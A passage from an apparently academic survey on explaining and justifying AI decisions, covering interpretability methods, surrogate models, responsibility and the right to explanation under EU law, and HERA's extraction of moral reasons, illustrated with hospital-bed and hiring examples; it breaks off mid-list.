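A derivation is still possible, but it is no longer very useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can compute its output for any input. Someone could therefore deduce B's score from B's readings, but the deduction might take millions of multiplications, and she still wouldn't know what about B mattered.

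A technician can also still intervene by changing a reading and running the network again. But there may no longer be a fixed weight, such as 0.01 per life-year, because the effect of one reading can depend on all the others. Some readings are also so closely correlated in real patients that changing one alone describes a patient who could not exist.

Contrasts become harder too, because B's lead came apart neatly only because the formula adds its parts. Suppose the score were the survival chance *multiplied* by life-years ÷ 40. A would score 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and B would score 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, a lead of 0.25. To see how much of this comes from life-years, start with A's values and swap in B's one at a time:

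- If life-years go first, the score rises by 0.40 to 0.60, and B's lower survival chance then takes off 0.15.
- If survival goes first, the score falls by 0.05 to 0.15, and B's life-years then add 0.30.

Life-years therefore contribute either 0.40 or 0.30, depending on the order. SHAP, one of the explanation tools that Mattioli and colleagues describe, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders. For these two patients, the average is 0.35 for life-years and −0.10 for survival. Averaging is a sensible convention, and the parts add up to the right total, but nothing in the multiplied score makes 0.35 the true contribution of life-years.

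As for a mechanism, the network has plenty of parts, but none of them comes with the label "life-years".

### What exactly is hidden, and from whom?

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) starts from Paul Humphreys's influential definition of opacity. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be elements that she could cite to explain the system's output or some other step in its working. Humphreys calls opacity essential when she could not come to know them all. On Zednik's reading, whether she could depends on practical limits such as time, money and computing power, so better tools could make some systems less opaque.

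By this definition, the formula is opaque to A's family only until someone shows it to them, but the network may stay opaque even to its own engineers. The word "all" makes the definition rather strict. Vaassen treats opacity as a matter of degree: a system is opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. That seems to suit the hospital case better, because A's family might learn a good deal about the verdict without learning everything.

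Zednik argues that people in different roles need to know different elements. He borrows four questions from David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science, and they apply to the hospital roughly as follows.

| Question | Who mainly asks it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | The nurse who enters the readings | Which values go in and what number comes out |
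| Why does it do that? | The doctor who assigns the bed, the patients, a regulator | Which features of the patients the score tracks |
| How does it do it? | The engineers | The steps between the readings and the score |
| Where does it do it? | The engineers, sometimes a regulator | The hardware that carries out the steps, or the country that holds the data |

It follows, unexpectedly, that most of these people don't need to look inside the system. They can answer a why-question, in Zednik's sense, by looking at the facts in the world that the system has learned to track. He retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographers had taken all the pictures of friendly tanks in sunshine and all those of enemy tanks under cloud, and the network was sorting them by weather. A list of its inputs and outputs would have looked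 excellent. Similarly, the hospital's network could be scoring patients by which scanner the staff had used, if the sickest patients usually went to the portable one.

Zednik's division of questions is useful for everyday work but a little too tidy for a dispute. If A's family suspect the hospital has given them the wrong answer to their why-question, they may need an expert who can ask how the system works. His why-questions also don't cover whether the features the system tracks are good grounds for a decision.

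Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about the computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data it used.

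A person can have one of these kinds of transparency without another. A's family could have functional transparency as soon as they read the formula, but without run transparency they would not find out that a nurse had typed 10 when she meant 20. The network's engineers, by contrast, know the code, which may be quite short, and can log every step of a run, but they can't state the rule that the weights amount to in any manageable form.

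### Understanding instead of explanation

Páez thinks that, because of problems like these, researchers should aim instead for *understanding*, which is compatible with some falsehood. Traditional theories require an explanation to be true, and he doubts that anyone can reach the true causal story of how a deep network made a decision. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the paths of the tunnels, and these distortions help passengers understand the system, provided that the lines, stations and interchanges are right.

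He has other reasons for the change. Understanding depends on the person, and a doctor or parole officer who uses a model won't become a computer scientist. He also thinks researchers have exaggerated the link between explanation and trust. Two people can receive the same explanation of equally accurate predictions and still differ over whether to rely on them, because one has more to lose.

Páez holds that understanding why something happens requires the ability to answer what-if questions about it. Someone who has heard only that greenhouse gases cause global warming knows why the Earth is warming, but she doesn't understand why if she has no idea what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. Hills likewise holds that people who understand a moral claim must be able to judge similar cases.

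Páez's claim that true explanations are out of reach seems too strong. If technicians rerun the network with a healthier kidney reading for A, and A's score rises above B's, then it is true that the network would have ranked A first on that reading. Páez also points to the randomness in training. That makes it hard to explain why a network has the weights it has, but a trained scoring network will normally give the same readings the same score every time.

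Páez replies that people who rerun a model with changed inputs can form only generalisations with "a very weak inductive base", and that genuine what-if reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works. Vaassen thinks less knowledge is enough, since a person can understand that turning a volume knob changes the loudness without knowing how the knob is connected to the speaker. Who is right seems to depend on what the person needs. One true fact about A's verdict may be enough for A's family. But a doctor who will use the network for years has to anticipate what it will do with patients it hasn't been tested on, and she can't learn that from reruns on A.

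### When a simplification helps and when it misleads

Páez recommends seeking this wider understanding through surrogate models, simpler models that imitate the original. If analysts found that the hospital's old formula imitated the network's scores well for most patients, they could present the formula as an explanation of the network.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that explanations of this kind must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate matched the network in every case, the hospital would no longer need the network. For high-stakes decisions, she wants people to use models that are interpretable from the start.

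Will Fleisher replies in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that science is full of idealisations, deliberate simplifications that scientists know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as taking up no space and not attracting one another, but people still learn from it how pressure depends on temperature. A surrogate might help in the same way if its distortions don't matter for the question at hand. Páez takes a similar idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, that a model can be "true enough" for one purpose but not for another.

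How well the formula explains the network depends on the purpose of the explanation. Suppose the network follows the formula closely when the survival chance is above 0.3, but ignores life-years below that. The formula then explains the verdict on A and B very well. But suppose D has a survival chance of 0.2 and 38 years to gain, while E has a survival chance of 0.5 and 15 years to gain. The formula gives D 0.50 and E 0.45, so D should get the bed. The network gives D only 0.12, and E gets it. If D's family had read the formula, they would believe that his long life expectancy had counted heavily in his favour, when it had not counted at all.

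Emily Sullivan addresses this kind of problem in *SIDEs* (2024). She agrees with Fleisher that falsehood by itself is no objection, but argues that a distortion counts as an idealisation only if it has a purpose and researchers have grounds for thinking that it doesn't defeat that purpose. She finds that the leading feature-importance and counterfactual tools are liable to fail this test. In an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, she argued that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a complex model is often a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world. If nobody has checked whether the network's scores track how long patients live, the doctors will learn little about their patients even from a perfect surrogate.

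So Fleisher and Sullivan disagree less than it may seem. Both accept that a false model can help, which leaves the question of whether anyone has checked where a particular model fails. Páez adds that users also need to know where it fails, and wants surrogates to be "absolutely transparent about their limitations". Chemists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, but D's family was not warned of any such limits.

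Making the surrogate more accurate doesn't always solve the problem. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of work in engineering and related fields, warns that a simple surrogate can misrepresent a complex or strongly nonlinear model. Researchers therefore often choose more flexible surrogates, including neural networks, which then need explaining themselves.

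Another option is to demand a guarantee that the explanation is correct. Mattioli and colleagues contrast surrogates, most of which lack such a guarantee, with formal methods such as abductive explanation, which looks for a minimal set of facts that fixes the verdict whatever the other facts might be. In the case of A and B under the original formula, the set contains all four numbers, since A could win if any one of them could take any value in its range. This explanation is certainly correct, but it doesn't simplify the case. If A stood to gain only 5 years, the explanation could leave out his survival chance, because even certain survival would give him only 0.65.

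A surrogate can also pass every test its makers try and still be the wrong one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats all explanations as surrogates that answer a chosen set of causal questions about a system. If two incompatible surrogates give the same answers to those questions, they will do equally well as explanations. The formula and the rule "the patient with more life-years wins" both predict that B beats A, and testing more pairs like A and B would never separate them. They would disagree about a patient with a survival chance of 0.9 and 12 life-years and another with 0.5 and 20. The formula favours the first patient, by 0.66 to 0.50, and the life-years rule favours the second.

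### Judging explanations of a network's insides

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal computations to find the steps the network actually takes. In 2025 and 2026, several papers applied the philosophy of explanation directly to this field.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid explanation in this field. It must concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and make predictions that could turn out false. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. If the hospital's software looked up every score in a table, the formula could match all of its outputs and still be a bad account of how the software worked, because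 the software would never multiply anything.

For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself. They class reading a chain of thought as a way to explain the whole system, which includes how the developers prompt the network and sample from it. So even a very informative chain of thought would not be a mechanistic explanation in their sense.

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two groups of researchers gave apparently valid but contradictory accounts of the mechanisms in the same model. To choose between such accounts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the qualities that philosophers have wanted in a scientific theory, including accuracy, simplicity, success with new data, appeal to general laws (from Hempel and Oppenheim), and the ability to explain many observations with the same materials.

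They also include a quality that the physicist David Deutsch calls being hard to vary. A good explanation should not bend to fit whatever turns up. They express this with the formula

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data given explanation E, and k(E) is a measure of E's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase this value.

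Suppose someone has a simple account of the hospital's network and wants to add an exception for one patient it doesn't fit. If the exception takes 20 bits to write down and makes the observed scores eight times as probable, it adds 20 bits of complexity but only 3 bits of accuracy (since 2³ = 8), so the original account was better. If the exception instead covered hundreds of patients and added 50 bits of accuracy, the original account was missing something.

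Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade four methods by these criteria:

- Clustering, which sorts a network's inputs or internal activity into groups, is easy to test but fails to give causes.
- Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few active features, do fairly well on accuracy. But researchers can keep adding features without much justification.
- Circuit analysis finds connected parts that carry out a task. It does give causes, but it tends to treat each circuit separately and seldom appeals to general laws.
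- Compact proofs turn an explanation into a proof that the network will reach at least a certain level of accuracy. A better explanation should give a stronger guarantee with a shorter proof.

Compact proofs get the best grades, but those grades are the two authors' own judgements against a rubric. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how researchers infer claims about mechanism from their findings. Suppose researchers can read a patient's postcode off the activity of the hospital's network. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. If they then disable a component and the scores change, this shows that the component matters, but not what it does. It might help to estimate survival or life-years, or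 the other parts might work badly without it.

Neuroscientists have run into the same difficulty. When they temporarily silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that depend on it. Hu and colleagues note that parts of a neural network can also compensate for a missing component. They recommend that, before intervening on a component, researchers state what it is supposed to do and predict which quantities should change and which should stay the same.

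A network may not have one correct explanation. Williams and colleagues criticise the search for a single true way of dividing a network into parts. The number of features that a sparse autoencoder finds depends on the settings researchers choose, and many in the field treat this as a defect. Williams and colleagues answer that biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the real one, and that different divisions of a network may suit different purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network does contain one ideal explanation of its behaviour, though they agree that the best explanation to give someone depends on that person's concepts and aims.

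The pluralist view is attractive when the rival accounts describe different levels, but it doesn't help when two accounts contradict each other about the same steps. At most one of them can be right, and finding out which, if either, requires an experiment.

### What philosophy has changed

Interventionism has made the clearest difference to how researchers work. In a framework called causal abstraction, which draws partly on philosophical work on causation, researchers propose that a network carries out a simple causal model. They match groups of neurons to that model's variables, then check whether intervening on the neurons has the effects the causal model predicts.

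In the hospital example, suppose a researcher thinks the network follows the original formula for patients like A and B, and that a certain group of neurons carries life-years. She can run the network on A, replace the activity of those neurons with their activity from B's run, and look at the score. If she is right, A's score should rise from 0.58 to 0.78, because he keeps 0.48 for survival and gets B's 0.30 for life-years. If it rises only to 0.60, her account is wrong, even if she can read life-years off those neurons perfectly.

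The criteria for good explanations have had less effect so far. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field still has no settled measure of simplicity, so people can't compare explanations by how accurate they are for their complexity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still "largely a qualitative science", which relies more on human judgement of results than on simple governing laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the whole project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn.

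Philosophers cannot work out from theory which explanations people will understand. When Páez wrote, experiments on this were few and rather narrow. One that he cites compared decision tables with other formats for presenting credit decisions, and all 51 participants were graduate business students.

A's family could fully understand the hospital's original formula without any interpretability research and still ask why B's extra years should outweigh A's better chance of surviving.

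## When does explaining a verdict also justify it?

Suppose the hospital tells A's family that its ethics committee chose the formula and decided how much weight to give life-years. That fully explains why B got the bed, but the family wants to know whether the committee was right. To justify the verdict, the committee would have to argue for the weights. It might say that a scarce bed should do as much good as possible, and that years of life are a fair measure of good. The family might reply that this measure always puts old people last.

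The explanation still helps, because it shows what the hospital has to defend. An explanation also justifies a verdict when the facts that produced the verdict are true, count in its favour, and outweigh everything that counts against it. The last condition is hard to meet, because it covers facts the system ignored. If A needed the bed only because a surgeon at the same hospital had made a mistake, he might have a special claim to it, but no account of how the software reached its scores would include the mistake.

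Some philosophers respond by asking for better explanations, while others want institutions to stop trying to explain individual outputs and justify their decisions instead.

### Answering for a decision

Schmidt, Baum and colleagues want better explanations because they think someone must be able to answer for decisions that people make with a machine's help. In their main example, Herbert, a personnel manager, uses software to rank job applicants, and it ranks April, a Black woman, too low because of her race and gender. If the company let the software reject her automatically, it would be hard to find anyone to blame. The developers may have been unable to foresee this result, and they may even have built the least biased system possible. But it seems that April, unlike someone who loses out in a natural disaster, should be able to hold somebody to account. So Schmidt and colleagues usually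 want a human to make the final decision, though they allow exceptions when there is no time for this, as in some road emergencies.

Putting Herbert in charge isn't enough to make him directly responsible for discriminating against April. According to a condition widely discussed in philosophy, people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the relevant description. Someone who flips a light switch and electrocutes her neighbour through a freak fault knows that she is turning on a light, but she can't know that she is hurting anyone. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if he has good grounds to trust the software and can't see why it ranked her low, he can't know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could change this even if it never mentioned race. If it cited April's university, hobbies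 and postcode, Herbert might notice that the university is historically Black and question the ranking.

Suppose Herbert has put April among his top three candidates and the software has not. He has good but inconclusive reasons, such as her work experience, her excellent grades from Yale and her foreign language. The software may be biased or faulty, or it may have correctly detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Schmidt and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whatever he chooses. He can't avoid the problem by relying on the software only when it agrees with him, because then the company would gain nothing from having bought it.

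They recommend what they call a reason explanation. It states which considerations the system relied on, whether each counted for or against the recommendation, and how heavily. It also states when one consideration cancels or weakens another. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the credit for attending Yale, and also as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who is rather unscrupulous, agrees that Yale no longer counts, but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. A reason explanation would show him exactly where he and the software differ. From a counterfactual explanation ("the software would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the school"), he could not tell whether the bribe cancelled a point in her favour, counted against her, or both.

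Reason explanations report the system's motivating reasons, in a loose sense that doesn't require the system to be aware of anything. They therefore have to include its mistakes. An explanation gives Herbert material for a justification, but to justify the verdict he still has to work out whether the considerations are true and whether they are good reasons.

"Arbitrary" seems too strong a word for what Herbert does without an explanation. Suppose the company had reviewed a hundred past disagreements between managers and the software and found that the software was right in eighty. Following it would then be a reasonable bet. Such a record is hard to compile in hiring, because a company seldom finds out how rejected applicants would have done. Even with an excellent record, Herbert could not tell whether April's case was one of the software's mistakes, or whether he was about to discriminate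 against her. The argument is therefore more convincing about responsibility than about rational choice. Herbert can choose rationally without an explanation, but he has little to say if April asks why he turned her down.

It is less clear that anyone can give Herbert the explanations he needs. Schmidt and colleagues admit that a neural network may contain nothing that resembles reasoning, and they suggest taking the reasons from a surrogate model instead. But if the surrogate misrepresents April's case, as the old formula misrepresented D's, Herbert will wrongly think he knows what he is doing. By their own condition on responsibility, he seems no better placed than before.

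### Justification without explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that such after-the-fact explanations are bound to fail and that people can manage without them. They argue that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Scientists still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it, largely because of the trials and institutions behind drugs in general. Conversely, a simple and transparent system for allocating donor organs might be fair except that driving a red sports car cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth. People who understood this system would trust it less.

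The paracetamol example has limited application to organ allocation, since a trial can measure pain but not whether an allocation is fair. Babic and colleagues agree that an allocation needs morally persuasive reasons. They hold that people can trust a model they don't understand as long as it is reliable and justifiable.

Babic and colleagues want people to assess AI decisions much as an appeal judge reviews a trial judge's ruling. The appeal judge asks whether the stated reasons are sound, even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, simply favours the police. People assessing an AI decision would likewise look for normative reasons that support it. For a patient low in the queue for a kidney, they would ask how badly he needs it, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how long he could expect to live compared with the other patients. Babic and colleagues would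 also allow for absolute rules, such as a rule that race must never enter into the decision.

Babic and colleagues then describe an extreme queue of 100 patients. The first 50 places go to white patients over 50 in poor health, and the last 50 go to Black patients aged 30 or under in good health. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this order to the Black patient in 57th place. The hospital might say that it drew the order at random, and that a neutral process can justify an unequal result. Babic and colleagues think this might be acceptable for vaccines in an emergency, but probably not for organs in ordinary times.

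The random-draw defence has a more basic problem. A random draw would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ tries, so nobody should believe the hospital without investigating how it made the list. An institution that justifies a verdict by the fairness of its process has to show what the process was. The same goes for a rule against considering race, because people can't tell whether the hospital followed the rule unless they know something about what produced the queue.

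In another of Babic and colleagues' examples, a clinic treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The policy may still be defensible if white patients are sicker overall, but it may not be if the clinic is failing to detect illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues say the answer depends on why the imbalance occurs, so here too, judging the policy requires a causal explanation.

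The appeal court comparison also has an exception. Its proponents concede that evidence of a bribe would matter, however good the trial judge's written reasons were. Discrimination seems similar. If the software rejected April because of her race, she has a complaint even if a reviewer could find good grounds for rejecting her.

Babic and colleagues could reply that auditors can often detect discrimination by comparing thousands of decisions, without a faithful account of any single one. This is a good reply, and it considerably narrows the dispute. They also don't oppose understanding models, and they still favour simple, interpretable ones where these work. They are right that a justification doesn't need a complete account of how a model works, but it does need any causal facts that bear on whether the decision was wrong. Those facts are central in cases of discrimination or a rigged process.

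Another worry is that an institution can decide first and find a justification later, because several different arguments can support the same decision. Babic and colleagues describe a clinic that begins by treating the sickest patients and then, to even out the racial balance, switches to treating the poorest. Each policy may have some justification, but the clinic also has to justify the switch.

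An institution that justifies one verdict with a principle should have to apply the same principle to the next. Suppose the hospital defends giving B the bed on the basis of life-years, and its network then selects E over D, though D stood to gain far more years. The hospital must then change either its defence or its network. Anyone with both records can check for this inconsistency without looking inside the network.

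Babic and colleagues want humans to write the justifications. They don't think data about what people prefer can settle what is right, since slavery in America was wrong regardless of how many people supported it. However, the appeal court comparison seems to support letting AI systems write justifications too. If reviewers should judge written reasons on their merits and ignore what moved the author, it is unclear why it should matter whether the author was a person or a language model. One possible answer is that a person can be held accountable for the reasons they give.

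### Who stands behind the reasons?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, develop that answer from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that a speaker who asserts something takes responsibility for doing so. She owes reasons to anyone who challenges her claim, and she ought to accept what follows from it and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of leaving, hasn't grasped what he is saying. A parrot that reliably squawks "that is red" at red things isn't making a claim at all.

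Most people who write about the ethics of AI hold that machines can't bear moral responsibility. If they are right, and if Brandom is right that asserting something requires taking responsibility for it, then machines can't assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady call this a testimony gap, and argue that a machine's outputs can justify a belief or action only where a person vouches for them. People rarely notice the gap because somebody, such as a manufacturer or regulator, has usually vouched for the machine already.

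Anyone who vouches for a machine remains responsible for doing so. Having relied on the machine might excuse a mistake, but it doesn't justify the claim. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, similarly criticize an official who approves a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. In their view, she has stopped exercising her own agency and become an instrument of the system.

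People can still learn something from an output that no one vouches for. Sparrow and Flenady allow that someone who has watched the parrot can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby, though she is then responsible for the inference. Doctors could use the hospital's survival estimates in the same way after comparing them with earlier patients' outcomes.

Part of the case against machines also depends on what engineers have built so far. Sparrow and Flenady remark that ChatGPT's inability to stop at a red light counts against its having the concept of red, but driverless cars do stop at red lights. Their point about responsibility is much harder for engineers to overcome, since nobody can sensibly blame a car for failing to stop.

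How much the testimony gap matters for a reason-giving system depends on what the user takes on trust. The advisor in the earlier example told Tom not to lie to Dana about her novel, because she was about to quit her job based on his answer. Whether she is about to quit is a question of fact, so Tom needs to ask her or hear it from someone reliable. But he can work out for himself whether lying would take away her chance to make an informed decision, and whether that matters. He is then using the output as a prompt for his own thinking, as Landes and colleagues recommend, and nobody has to vouch for it. The testimony gap applies again if he can't decide how to weigh Dana's chance to make an informed decision against her feelings and accepts the advisor's verdict instead.

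Sparrow and Flenady let the community decide who may vouch for a machine, based on factors such as professional standing and a history of sound judgement. They don't always require an explanation of how the machine works. It may be enough that a person with good judgement has found the machine reliable over time.

### Trusting a machine like an expert

Patients routinely rely on medical reasoning they couldn't follow. Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that people can sometimes rely on opaque AI in a similar way. Ross builds on the philosopher John Hardwig's account of when a layperson does better to believe an expert than to think a question through alone. In such cases, the layperson hasn't carried out the inquiry, isn't able to, and can't assess the expert's evidence.

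Ross adapts these conditions to AI. Opaque AI may be acceptable for a serious task if no person or transparent model has done it on the same scale, no transparent model could do it as well, and nobody could explain the opaque model in the time available. The benefits must also outweigh the harm of failure and the harm of leaving the task undone. Ross is thinking of areas such as medicine, extreme weather and the food supply, where refusing to use a good but opaque model could do a lot of harm.

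Patients can trust doctors without understanding medicine because institutions license doctors and can strike them off, because these institutions have proved themselves over time, and because independent experts often reach the same conclusions. Several organisations are developing standards for AI that might become something like a licence. A long history is harder to replace. Ross tentatively suggests counting epochs, which are complete passes through a model's training data, instead of years. This seems a poor substitute, because repeated training on the same data doesn't give a model a record of handling real cases.

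Agreement among independent models is more promising. Suppose three advisors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. When they agree, they are therefore right 0.343 ÷ 0.370 of the time, or about 93%. But if they learned from the same texts and make the same errors, the figure stays at 70%. Ross therefore wants models with different designs and training data.

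For a moral advisor, though, it isn't clear where a figure like 70% would come from. People can check a weather forecast by waiting for the weather and survival estimates by counting survivors, but nothing that happens later will settle whether B should have had the bed. As Babic and colleagues put it, we have no "moral microscope". Ross doesn't claim otherwise, and wants humans to make the value judgements in each case however trustworthy the AI is.

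Some tests can partly substitute for a track record. Testers can try an advisor on easy cases, where the right verdict is clear, and reject it if it approves of torturing people for fun. This would catch some terrible advisors, but it reveals little about how an advisor handles the hard cases on which people most want advice. Testers can also check that the verdict stays the same when they change only the names in a case, but an advisor could pass that test and still be consistently wrong.

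A user can also judge the system's advice in hindsight, by asking herself a year later whether it was good. This is roughly how people learn which of their friends are wise. But after a year of taking the advice, she may be judging it by values she picked up from it.

None of this amounts to a track record like a weather forecaster's. Human moral advisors don't have one either, which is part of why moral experts are so hard to identify. The comparison with experts therefore gives decent support for relying on an opaque system's predictions, such as a patient's chance of survival, but very little for relying on its moral verdicts. A patient can do without her doctor's reasoning because she has other grounds for trusting the doctor. Someone who receives a moral verdict from a machine has far fewer such grounds, so trusting the verdict depends heavily on whether the stated reasons are good.

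### What people are owed

April and A's family didn't choose to rely on these systems, and the case for giving them reasons doesn't depend on whether the systems are reliable. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares people in their position to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who dies without learning what crime he is accused of. She also describes IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

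Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. It has to protect a weighty interest better than the alternatives would, and the burdens it imposes must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest in this case is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their interests to those who make the rules, plan their lives around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This ability matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts and employers.

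Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to give both causal and normative explanations of their rules. A teacher should be able to learn which rule led to her losing the job and what reasons support having that rule. Vredenburgh's right to explanation therefore includes a right to justification, which Babic and colleagues think is the right that really matters. They would make justifications mandatory for very sensitive decisions, such as who gets scarce medical care, and available on request for many others. For some high-frequency decisions, such as automated stock trades, they would not require individual justifications. They favor requiring justifications partly because a decision-maker then has to say something that other people can challenge.

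In *No right to an explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation. According to a notice from their research group, MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they accept that explanations are sometimes valuable but find that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Such a right is certainly difficult to apply where nobody can state the criteria in advance. A laboratory that wants to hire original scientists may recognise originality, but a rule that it could write down and explain to every applicant might select worse scientists. This seems a better reason to limit the right than to drop it, since a rejected applicant can still ask whether the laboratory had an accurate record of her publications.

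David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that a duty applies earlier, when the decision is being made. On their account, decision-makers owe *duties of consideration* to the people they make decisions about, and using an opaque system can violate those duties. On a view like this, April could have a complaint even if she never asked for an explanation, because Herbert owed her application proper consideration and instead relied on a ranking without knowing whether it reflected her merits.

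Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community. He argues that governments and technology companies increasingly use computer systems to govern people, and that such power is legitimate only if those subject to it can find out whether the right people are exercising it in the right way. He imagines a town that lets a computer choose 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of the choice. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up litter can't show that he has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any.

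On this view, an institution must be able to give explanations that would let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether it is using its power legitimately, but it doesn't have to explain every decision to everyone. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar thinks such explanations must show not only the decision rules but also that the training data is appropriate as evidence, the process is robust, and the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

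Lazar's argument also shows why a good justification of the outcome may not be enough. He thinks that people who get the outcome they should have got often have no valid complaint of their own, but that everyone else may still have one if nobody authorised the decision-maker. Even if the ethics committee is right about life-years and A should have lost, the public could still ask who gave the hospital the authority to settle such a controversial question and whether anyone can overrule it, and reasons for preferring B would not answer those questions.

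### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this creates a right to explanation.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A convincing account of some other procedure would therefore not be enough, and neither would a copy of the algorithm, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result,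 which is a counterfactual explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right for people significantly affected by decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk systems, including many that employers use for hiring and banks use for credit. They can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 relies on the same classification of high-risk systems, so people probably won't be able to use it until then.

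Neither provision requires the reasons to be good, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, rule out some reasons. A hospital could probably satisfy the court's standard by telling A's family how many more life-years he would have needed to get the bed, without explaining why life-years should count.

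## How are systems built to give moral reasons, and how are the reasons graded?

Engineers have used three main methods to build systems that give moral verdicts. Some write moral principles in logic and have a program derive both the verdict and the reasons from them. Others train a neural network on many human verdicts, which can produce a system that can't give reasons. More recently, people have used general-purpose language models, which will write an argument for almost any verdict.

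### Deriving reasons from a formula

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library that works out whether an action is permissible under a chosen moral principle. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (2019), Lindner and Möllney added a component that gives the reasons for each verdict. A person first has to describe the situation as a formal model. The model lists the available actions and their consequences, what causes what, and what the agent intends by each action. It also gives each action and consequence a number for how good or bad it is.

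In the main example, a runaway trolley is about to kill person 1. A bystander can pull a lever to send it down a second track, where it will kill person 2. The model gives each death −1 and each survival +1, and counts pulling the lever and refraining as neutral. By stipulation, refraining never causes anything, so the description of the case already distinguishes causing harm from letting it happen.

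HERA counts an action as the cause of an outcome if both occur and the outcome would not have occurred without the action. One of its principles, do-no-harm, permits an action *a* if the following holds for every consequence *c*:

Bad(*c*) → ¬Causes(*a*, *c*)

The test requires that if *c* is bad, *a* does not cause it. Pulling the lever fails because it causes the death of person 2, while refraining passes.

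HERA could explain the second verdict by printing the whole formula, but that would be long even for such a simple case. It looks for the parts that matter. If the bystander refrains, person 1 dies and person 2 survives, so only those two outcomes need checking. Let *r* stand for refraining, *d* for the death of person 1 and *s* for the survival of person 2. Refraining is then permissible if

(Bad(*d*) → ¬Causes(*r*, *d*)) and (Bad(*s*) → ¬Causes(*r*, *s*)).

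An if–then statement of this kind is true when its first part is false or its second part is true. The death is bad, so the first bracket can be true only because refraining does not cause it. The second bracket is true twice over, since the survival isn't bad and refraining doesn't cause it either. From this HERA extracts three kinds of reason:

- A sufficient reason is a smallest set of true conditions that guarantees the verdict. There are two here. One is that refraining causes neither the death nor the survival. The other is that refraining does not cause the death and the survival is not bad.
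- A necessary reason is a condition without which the verdict would have been different. If refraining had caused the death of person 1, it would have been impermissible, so "refraining does not cause the death" is a necessary reason. Another is that the survival of person 2 is not both bad and caused by refraining.
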